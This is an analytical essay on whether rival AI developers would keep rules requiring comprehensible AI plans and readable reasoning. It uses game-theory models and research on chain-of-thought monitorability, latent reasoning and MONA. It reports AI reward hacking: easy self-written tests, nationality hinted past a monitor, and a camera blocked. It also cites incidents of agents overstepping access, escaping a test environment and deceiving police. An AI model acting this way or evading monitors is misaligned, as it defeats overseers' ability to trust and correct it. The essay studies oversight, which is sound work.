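# Incentives to defect from limits that keep AI plans comprehensible to humans

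## What the restriction is and the games used to model it

A *legibility restriction* is a rule that an AI system may act only on plans, or reason only in forms, that people can understand. An AI system can find ways to plan a project or write software that no person would have found, and people can understand only some of these once they see them. The rule is meant to allow oversight, since someone who understands a plan can object to it before anything happens. But the rule may also exclude the system's best work, which gives any developer or state in competition with others a reason to drop it. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, has a few standard models for studying whether rivals can keep a common rule when each might do better by breaking it.

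### Plans a reviewer can follow

*The Open Agency Model*, by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, describes roughly how AI could work under a restriction on plans. Drexler wants to replace the picture of a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may be opaque to everyone outside it. In his alternative, some models generate many candidate plans and other models criticise and compare them. People choose among the plans, as the companion essay *Role Architectures* makes explicit, and further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. The planners produce far more plans than anyone uses, and Drexler remarks in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

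Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer asks such a planner how to make the training of its next model cheaper, and allows it to propose only steps that a reviewer can check. The planner returns twenty plans. For nineteen of them, the reviewers can say what each step changes and why it should help, and the best of these would cut the cost by 20 per cent. The planner forecasts that the twentieth would cut it by 35 per cent. That plan consists of several thousand small, interlocking changes to the training code, and the reviewers cannot follow the planner's explanation of it. When they try some of the changes separately, each makes things worse. They have found no fault in the plan as a whole, but they cannot tell whether it has one, so under the rule they reject it.

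The developer settles for 20 per cent. The 15 points it gave up are the *capability cost* of the restriction, which is the performance lost, or the extra computing used, because people have to understand what the system does. A commenter on Drexler's essay raised the basic competitive worry, doubting that such an arrangement would be fast or cheap enough for the work people want from advanced AI, or could beat a hostile rival system.

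### Readable reasoning, and reasoning nobody can read

Reviewers can judge a comprehensible plan without knowing how the system arrived at it, so requiring comprehensible plans differs from requiring readable reasoning. A restriction on plans alone leaves some room for hidden aims, because a system might reason opaquely and then produce a tidy plan that omits the real purpose of one step. A system might also reason in plain English and still produce a plan too large for anyone to hold in mind, so a restriction on reasoning alone does not ensure that anyone can assess the result.

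The AI reasoning that humans can read today comes mostly from the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down the working of a hard maths problem. A model can compute only so far in a single step (researchers call this its depth), so it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in, and continues.

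Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this text is worth reading. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upwards through a stack of layers as the model produces each piece of text. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model has written, so any long enough series of dependent steps must go through the chain of thought. And because models learn from human writing, they tend to use that text much as people use language. Korbak and colleagues think a model may also write out reasoning it could have done silently, from habit, but they trust this much less because training could remove the habit or a model could learn to override it.

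Their argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning on a hard task must appear in the text. The incriminating part could still stay inside the model, and some harmful acts may need little reasoning.

*Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell from a model's visible reasoning what the model is doing and why. (The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also counts evidence from a system's actions and outputs.) *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures related to monitorability. Legibility is whether a human can read and follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. A chain of thought can be legible but have poor coverage if every sentence is clear but an important step is missing. Researchers use a separate term, faithfulness, for whether the text reflects the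 model's actual reasoning.

*Latent reasoning*, also called neuralese, is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers without writing it out as text. Its appeal is that the internal state can carry much more information than text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a written token, which is a word or piece of a word, carries about 15 bits. The internal state in its example holds 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits, which is about 2,700 times as much. This extra capacity doesn't necessarily make a model 2,700 times better at anything, but it can help with reasoning that is awkward to do in text. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experimental system called COCONUT whose internal vectors can hold several lines of reasoning at once, whereas a written argument would have to go through them one at a time.

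A model built this way might never need to put its thoughts into words, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it would then lose the safety advantage of the chain of thought. In practice, a restriction on reasoning would have to forbid latent reasoning, or at least limit how much a model can do between written notes.

### Who gains and who bears the harm

A second developer with the same planner and no restriction accepts the twentieth plan and saves 35 per cent, while its rival saves 20. It can spend the difference on a larger model or on undercutting the rival's prices. Defection is attractive partly because the rival is still giving up capability to keep to the restriction. Hashim reports the same fear about readable reasoning, that competition will push companies towards training methods that improve performance but make the reasoning less legible. The size of the gain in practice has to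 be measured.

If a plan that nobody understood goes wrong, it may harm people who had no part in the decision. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents from that year in which developers' AI agents damaged or deceived outsiders. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google's Gemini got out of a third party's test environment and hacked multiple companies, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Not all of this can be blamed on unreadable reasoning. According to Hashim, many people think OpenAI could have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion much sooner by monitoring its models' chains of thought better. But the incidents show that when a developer takes a risk, the harm often falls on others.

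In the most extreme case, defection harms everyone, including the defector. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that states would race to build it only if they thought it could overpower the armed forces of a great power, and that a technology that strong would also threaten the state that built it if it got out of control. How much of the danger falls on the defector does much to determine which game the rivals are playing.

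### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Take two equal rivals, A and B. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, either to *restrain* (keep the legibility restriction) or to *defect* (drop it). Four payoffs describe everything that can happen to one of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives their usual names:

- T, the temptation, for defecting alone
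- R, the reward, for mutual restraint
- P, the punishment, for mutual defection
- S, the sucker's payoff, for restraining alone

A payoff includes everything the player cares about, such as revenue, military strength and the chance of a disaster. For most purposes only the order of the four payoffs matters, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses about its own tables.

A choice is *dominant* if it leaves a player better off whatever the other does. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses equilibrium to test which outcomes are stable. Mutual restraint is stable by this test if neither rival would gain by dropping the restriction when it expects the other to keep it. The tables below rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

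### The prisoner's dilemma

Here the order is T, R, P, S.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by restraining. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by restraining. Defection is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B, so both defect and get 2 when both could have had 3. This ordering of payoffs fits cases where, whatever the rival does, the advantage of unrestricted planning outweighs the extra danger to the defector.

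Advocates of racing tend to see AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that *Against racing to AGI* describes and rejects. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, also classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons. If both states sign and enforce a verifiable limit, they keep rough parity, but the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the other state holds back.

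Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium here, and trust does not help, because a developer certain that its rival will keep the restriction has even more to gain by dropping it. Moving in turn does not help either. The encyclopedia cites David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. The farmer whose corn ripens second knows that the first, once helped, will have no reason to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Restraint becomes stable only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty large enough to push T below R, or if the rivals meet again and defecting now brings losses later.

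### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can hunt a hare alone. The highest payoff is for mutual cooperation (R), followed by defecting while the other cooperates (T), mutual defection (P), and cooperating while the other defects (S).

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

(The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the game a little more loosely, with R best, S worst, and T and P in either order.) Only the top two payoffs have changed places, but neither choice is dominant any more. A does best to restrain if B restrains and to defect if B defects. If neither side chooses at random, there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual defection, and both sides prefer the first.

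Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it fits a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because such a race risks war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and an extreme concentration of power inside the winning state. A government that took those risks seriously would not want to build superintelligence if it believed its rival was holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats their paper as part of a shift away from earlier race-to-the-bottom models. But their argument is about whether to build superintelligence. It applies to a legibility restriction only if acting on plans nobody understands is dangerous enough to the defector to outweigh the advantage of defecting, and that may well be false for a modest planning tool.

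Stable restraint in a stag hunt needs assurance, and it is possible to work out how much. Let *p* be the probability A gives to B's restraining. Restraining is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)S to A, and defecting is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)P. Restraining is better when

*p* > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

The sizes of the payoffs now matter, not only their order. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for restraining alone (their table has to be read with the column player's number first). With these numbers, a state should restrain if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. In the encyclopedia's stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare whatever the other does, and 0 for waiting for the stag alone, so each needs to be at least 75 per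 cent sure of the other. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, should restrain in the first example and defect in the second.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification need not be perfect. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each side see that the other is complying, which is all a stag hunt requires. This assurance can fail. In their example, the United States builds superintelligence even though it thinks the system has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, because it thinks that holding back would leave a 20 per cent chance of China building one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own.

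### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and one who swerves loses face. Each most wants to keep going straight while the other swerves, but crashing is worse than losing face. The payoffs are T, R, S, P, from best to worst.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

*GT-HarmBench* uses chicken to model brinkmanship. In chicken, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is worse for a player than restraining alone. This ranking would fit legibility restrictions if people could contain the damage from one developer's unread plans but not from two developers' at once. A developer that saw its rival defect would then prefer to stay behind and keep its own restriction.

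Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in chicken, because either side would defect if it were sure the other would not. If neither side randomizes, the stable outcomes are the two in which one rival drops the restriction and the other keeps it. Each therefore has a motive to commit to defecting first and visibly, for instance by building its next model around latent reasoning before the other has decided. Threatening to defect in response is also less credible than in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, where defecting is the best reply to a defector. In chicken, a developer that carried out the threat would be choosing its own worst outcome.

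## How much capability readable reasoning and plans cost

Whether a developer gains by dropping the legibility restriction depends on how much the developer loses by keeping it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured part of that loss, the part that comes from choosing a model whose written reasoning is easier to monitor.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

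OpenAI built 13 evaluations of monitorability, with a second AI model acting as the monitor. In some of them, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which of a few possible routes the model took to a solution, or predict whether the model cheated on a coding task.

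The researchers then trained models of different sizes. The largest used about 100 times as much computing as the smallest in pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text. All then went through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the same maths, science and coding problems. OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it writes before answering. It then compared the monitorability of models with the same average score on three standard tests.

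A small model at high reasoning effort could often match a larger one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computing per token, so it can do more reasoning that doesn't appear in the text, while a small model has to write more of its reasoning down. OpenAI calls the extra computing this writing takes the *monitorability tax*.

OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer running the large model with extra computing power available for each answer can let that model reason for longer, or switch to the smaller model and let it reason for much longer. OpenAI found that switching gives up a little capability and gains far more monitorability.

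OpenAI trained each model in the study only once, and the medium-sized one fell well off the trend, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The tests resembled the training problems, and the comparison ignored waiting time, which could make a slow, wordy model unsuitable for some products. The biggest limitation here is that every model reasoned in text, so the results show what a developer gives up by picking the more readable of two such models, but not what it would gain by abandoning text altogether.

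### Guesses of threefold and tenfold

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report, Delaney, Guest and Araujo use "monitorability tax" more broadly, to mean all the costs to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. They worry that systems that don't reason in human language might match the performance of readable ones at a lower cost. They think the size of the tax relative to the benefit to society determines whether voluntary agreements between companies would be enough or governments would have to step in.

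Nobody knew how large the capability penalty for readable reasoning would be, so the institute's researchers asked a miscellaneous sample of technical people in AI safety how much more efficient latent reasoning would be than readable reasoning by the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work). The median guess was tenfold, but the guesses varied hugely. One of the report's co-authors guessed that coordination would probably fail if the penalty was more than about threefold.

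If both guesses are right, a readable-reasoning norm would not last until the point where many people think it matters most. But the respondents were predicting the performance of systems that did not exist, and the co-author put a question mark after the threefold figure. A tenfold gain in efficiency also means getting the same result with a tenth of the computing, which doesn't make a developer ten times as capable.

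### Why readable reasoning started out free

Developers adopted chain of thought because it made models better, and it had the added benefit of giving them a chance to monitor the models' reasoning. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) trained small language models on grade-school maths problems, with and without written working. A model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 38.3 per cent of the test problems right when it answered directly and 71.5 per cent when it wrote out its steps. For GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the figures were 19.1 and 42.7 per cent.

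As long as models could barely reason except in text, developers gave up no capability by promising to keep reasoning in text. Breaking that promise would have made their own models worse, so they had no incentive to defect.

But the text that helps a model most is not always text that people can follow. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a mild example. During reinforcement learning, the model began to mix languages in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward for keeping to one. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the reward kept the language consistent, left maths scores comparable and lowered coding scores slightly. The report's justification for the reward is that people find the output more readable. The reward dealt with only one of the ways in which reasoning can become hard to read.

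### The legibility tax

Six months earlier, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had found a much larger loss of capability from making solutions readable. The OpenAI team used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. First they trained a model by rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several different ways, and by late in training were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate than they had been with solutions from before the training.

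Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for accuracy and legibility together. Their method uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates as correct, but they must actually be correct when it is prompted to be "helpful" and incorrect when it is prompted to be "sneaky". The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the incorrect ones it rated as correct, and the cycle repeats.

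After several rounds, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover had become substantially more accurate, though still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60 per cent for the prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only for correct answers.

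Kim and Lee argue that much of the accuracy lost to readability comes from making one model both solve problems and write solutions that are easy to check. They train one model, the solver, only to get answers right. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. In their test, translation barely reduced accuracy, from 57.0 per cent to 56.9 per cent, while a prover trained in roughly the older way got 22.3 per cent. However, they didn't check whether people found the translations easier to judge, and they note that the older method may have done badly partly because it gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof.

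A translator suits restrictions on plans better than restrictions on reasoning. It has to keep the solver's answer but doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning, so it wouldn't help a monitor looking for hidden aims in that reasoning. A restriction on plans only requires the finished plan to be clear. But a translator can help with that only if a short, clear account of the plan exists, and there may be none for a plan made of thousands of interlocking changes.

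### Reasoning that never becomes text

The larger threat to readable reasoning is latent reasoning, which a model does in its internal state rather than in words. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, made an early attempt to build such a model at a serious scale. They thought it seemed wasteful to make a model put its internal reasoning into words one at a time. Their model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens of text. Before producing each token, it passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly. With 32 passes, its eight layers are equivalent to 132.

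More passes improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, until it was using as much computing as a model with 50 billion parameters. Because the extra passes use more computing, this isn't the kind of saving the institute's survey asked about. Geiping and colleagues showed that a model can reason at length without writing its reasoning down. Their design also needs less memory than long written reasoning and doesn't need worked examples to learn from. They present it as an addition to written reasoning rather than a replacement.

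Early attempts to replace written reasoning had limited success. Fan and colleagues report that one of the best earlier methods matched written reasoning on GPT-2 but scored 9.2 percentage points lower on a 3-billion-parameter model. If that gap had persisted, keeping reasoning readable would still not have reduced the capability of large models.

Fan and colleagues closed most of the gap with a method called LOTUS, which trains each internal position to match one token of a written solution. To answer a question, the model refines all the positions at once in six passes, without writing the tokens out, and then gives its answer. On the 3-billion-parameter model, LOTUS scored 70.0 per cent against 71.5 per cent for written reasoning, and its reasoning took 133 milliseconds instead of 339. When the training solutions were full sentences instead of bare equations, LOTUS matched written reasoning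 on accuracy and reasoned 6.9 times as fast.

Other work from 2026 has found similar savings. In a speed test in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), a latent method kept 97 per cent of the accuracy of written reasoning and answered 3.9 times as fast. The best older methods kept 94 per cent at twice the speed or 91 per cent at 3.9 times. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial recommendation system that replaces about 2,840 tokens of written reasoning with 10 latent ones. Its measured inference load fell by 71 per cent, roughly a factor of 3.5, at comparable quality.

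Several of these savings are above threefold, but they are not directly comparable to the co-author's threshold. The maths results come from small models on easy problems, where written reasoning is still slightly more accurate, so a developer would trade a little capability for speed. The tests by Fan and colleagues and in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* also ran one question at a time on one chip. A company serving thousands of users can generate text for many of them at once, which lowers the cost of written reasoning per user and may shrink the gap.

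Latent reasoning may be best used alongside written reasoning, since combining the two can beat either alone. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that written reasoning is better at exact, step-by-step work such as arithmetic, and latent reasoning at keeping several possible solutions open. In *LaTER* (2026), a model first explores a problem in its internal state, then switches to text to check its work and answer. It scored 80.0 per cent on a 2025 competition maths exam, 10 points more than with ordinary written reasoning, and used 33 per cent fewer tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that written reasoning and extra internal passes together improved a coding model by more than the sum of their separate gains, though using more than one extra pass was not worthwhile.

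This loss is more serious because it includes performance as well as speed. Hybrid models also make the restriction harder to define. They still produce a chain of thought that people can read, but in a design like LaTER's the text begins after the model has explored different approaches, so a reviewer may never see which ones it considered or why it dropped them. A rule requiring only readable text would allow this, whereas a ban on latent reasoning would prevent it but give up 10 points in this one test.

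LOTUS offers some hope of a compromise between written and latent reasoning. Fan and colleagues read the model's internal positions as if they were text and recovered 70.9 per cent of the tokens in the reference solutions. But their model had learned from written solutions, and a developer that trained latent reasoning only for results would have no reason to expect it to be as readable.

### Restricting plans

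Most of the evidence on lost capability concerns readable reasoning and only partly applies to comprehensible plans. The savings from latent reasoning come from not writing out steps, so a developer bound only by a restriction on plans could keep all of them, provided the finished plan was clear. Under the same restriction, a developer whose models reason entirely in plain English would still lose the benefit of any good plan its reviewers could not follow. The work on the legibility tax is closer to the case of plans because people had to check a finished product, although that product was the solution to a school maths problem.

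The main experiment on plans themselves is from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to stop AI systems from learning long strategies that earn a high reward in ways their developers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected future rewards.

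Because of the second term, the system can learn an early move that pays off many steps later, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that term and has the system maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing how things turn out. An action therefore earns credit for its long-term effects only if the overseer can see in advance why it should help. The system can still make long plans, but it has no incentive to learn ones that the overseer doesn't understand.

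Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Coding.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA its measured score was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
- **Loans.** A model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to catch. With MONA it scored lower, at about the best level possible without using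 nationality.
- **Boxes.** In a simple grid world, a program was meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in two. With MONA it pushed in one.

In each setting, MONA lowered the score that training optimized by removing points that models trained without it gained by cheating. Judged by what the researchers wanted, models trained with MONA did as well or better. A developer that looked only at the training score would still have seen a decline, and might have dropped the restriction to reverse it.

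Requiring comprehensible plans could still reduce performance in settings other than the ones tested here. Farquhar and colleagues built each test setting around a cheat, so the best opaque strategy was always a bad one. They acknowledge that MONA would also exclude excellent opaque strategies, such as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant, so an overseer scoring moves in advance would not have approved it. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly what the developer wants, so there is no cheating to prevent and the restriction can only make play worse. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, because the risks it guards against are still limited and it may reduce performance.

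How much a restriction on plans reduces performance depends on the overseer. The strictest version of MONA rewards an action only if the overseer could finish the job from there. A looser version rewards any action whose value the overseer can see, and an even looser one lets the overseer consult a research team or a prediction market. In the loosest version, the overseer waits for the results, which is ordinary training again. Farquhar and colleagues expect measured reward to rise and safety to fall as the versions get looser. The people who set a restriction therefore partly choose how much capability is lost, and better overseers would reduce the loss.

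Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested an imperfect overseer. In the published results for a neural network, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 per cent of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The program never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this large loss of capability to too little training, as the best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Farquhar and colleagues had found that even a very noisy overseer could get good results if the program could plan a few steps further ahead.

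### Why the cost may grow

Reviewers improve more slowly than the systems they review. Kirchner and colleagues tested something like this gap by varying the size of the verifier. Their method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. They could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that a weak enough verifier cannot check the work at all. If they are right, and if people are in that verifier's position, a developer might at some point be unable to make its system's work legible even by giving up accuracy.

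A comparison of existing models gives weaker support. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. They cut each one off at various points, gave the fragments to a much weaker model, and recorded whether it could finish the problem. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the weaker model, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first. The models also come from different developers with different training methods, so the correlation doesn't show that making a given model more capable makes its reasoning less legible.

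Studies that follow models through training find no steady decline in monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between capability and monitorability, whose direction varied by model and subject. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little, though OpenAI warned that much larger runs might be different. The case that keeping reasoning readable will mean giving up more capability therefore rests mainly on the progress of latent methods, and less on any sign that written reasoning becomes less monitorable on its own as models improve.

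The argument about plans doesn't depend on latent reasoning. As a planner improves, more of its best plans are likely to be ones its reviewers could not have thought of, and the reviewers will be unable to follow some of those. Farquhar and colleagues add that a very capable system could do serious damage in a single step, so the overseer may have to approve its work in smaller and smaller steps. They don't know how much this would hold the system back.

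Reviewers who don't understand a plan can study it for longer, as Go players did with Move 37. If they come to understand it, the restriction has only delayed the plan. The delay still counts as a loss of capability, and it matters most when a rival without the restriction can act on a similar plan immediately.

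## How the size of the cost decides which game is played

Two rivals may face a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or no conflict at all, depending on how much capability they lose by limiting their AIs to plans humans can understand. A small model with invented numbers can show where one game turns into another.

### An illustrative model

Two otherwise equal developers compete for one prize, such as control of a market. A developer that keeps the restriction has strength 1, and one that drops it has strength *m*, the capability ratio. Each developer's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If *m* is 1.5 and only one developer defects, the defector wins with probability 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. If both keep the restriction or both defect, each wins half the time.

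The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A disaster destroys the prize, so then both get 0. The chance of a disaster is zero if both restrain, *p*₁ if one defects and *p*₂ if both do. This gives the four payoffs:

- R = 1/2
- T = (1 − *p*₁) × *m*/(1 + *m*)
- S = (1 − *p*₁) × 1/(1 + *m*)
- P = (1 − *p*₂)/2

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same rule for the chance of winning and also cancel the prize after a disaster, though in their model a disaster also causes the players a further loss. Other rules are just as reasonable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a curve on which even a tiny advantage makes victory certain if there is very little uncertainty about the technology. A different rule would change all the thresholds below, so the figures are only illustrations.

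Suppose that *p*₁ is 0.2 and *p*₂ is 0.3. The game then changes with *m* as follows.

| *m* | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 | Restraint is dominant |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.32 | Stag hunt |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Up to *m* = 1.29, restraint is better whatever the rival does, because for a defector the added danger would outweigh the benefit of winning more often. Between 1.29 and 1.67 the game is a stag hunt, and above 1.67 it is a prisoner's dilemma.

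As the gain in strength from defecting grows, defecting becomes the best reply to a defector before it becomes the best reply to a restrainer. A rival that has defected has already created a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and joining it adds only 10 percentage points, so a smaller gain is enough to justify defecting. In general, P is greater than S when *m* > 2(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂) − 1, and T is greater than R when *m* > 1/(1 − 2*p*₁), provided *p*₁ is below one half.

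### How sure each developer has to be

In the stag hunt at *m* = 1.5, a developer that defects against a restrainer gets 0.48 instead of 0.50, a loss of 0.02. A developer that restrains itself against a defector gets 0.32 instead of 0.35, a loss of 0.03. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the developer believes its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to restrain itself too, since 0.03/(0.02 + 0.03) = 0.6.

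The confidence a developer needs that the other will keep the restriction rises quickly with the capability cost, from about 33 per cent at *m* = 1.4 to 85 per cent at 1.6 and 100 per cent at 1.67. Two developers that were each 70 per cent sure of the other would keep the restriction at 1.5 and drop it at 1.6. They would still trust each other as much and prefer mutual restraint, but a modest improvement in latent reasoning would have made the agreement too risky to keep.

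### How much danger makes restraint stable

By the same comparison, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when defection is dangerous enough that *p*₁ is at least (*m* − 1)/(2*m*). This threshold is about 17 per cent at *m* = 1.5, one third at *m* = 3 and 45 per cent at *m* = 10. (The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's threefold and tenfold guesses were about computing efficiency, not strength.) The threshold never exceeds one half, because a developer that already wins half the time can at best double its chances by defecting.

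At the other end of the scale, a very small advantage is enough to make defecting worthwhile. If one developer's defection carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, *m* only has to exceed 1.02. That is probably closer to the situation of a company deciding how its next coding assistant should reason. Unless the company counts a disaster as far worse than losing, the danger will do little to deter it, and the restriction will last only while it puts the company at almost no disadvantage or while something outside this model, such as a penalty, keeps it in place.

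### When the middle game is chicken

If *p*₁ is 0.1 and *p*₂ is still 0.3, no value of *m* gives a stag hunt. Restraint is dominant up to *m* = 1.25, the game is chicken between 1.25 and 1.57, and it is a prisoner's dilemma above 1.57. At *m* = 1.4, for example, T is 0.525, R is 0.5, S is 0.375 and P is 0.35.

At intermediate costs, the game depends on how much danger each defection adds. If the first defection adds more than the second (*p*₂ is less than twice *p*₁), the game is a stag hunt. If the second adds more, it is chicken. For example, if a single opaque system could escape control and cause the full harm alone, the game would be a stag hunt. If people could contain one such system but not two at once, it would be chicken.

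A developer needs to know how much danger its own defection adds, which may be much less than the total danger. Most of the published disagreement over whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma comes from different assumptions about this added danger or about how bad a disaster would be.

### RAND's model

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and an accelerated one, which is faster because it gives less priority to reducing risk. Dropping a legibility restriction would be one way to take the accelerated path.

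The first country to reach AGI gets A. The other still gets a smaller amount, B, because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. When either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the risks this creates, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

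Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), before subtracting *c*. If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ordered as in a stag hunt.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 60 = 15. If *c* is 10, the payoffs are T = 75, R = 70, P = 60 and S = 45, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, they are T = 65, R = 70, P = 50 and S = 35, which make it a stag hunt. The confidence each country needs in the other is the gain divided by the cost, which in the second case is 15/20, or 75 per cent.

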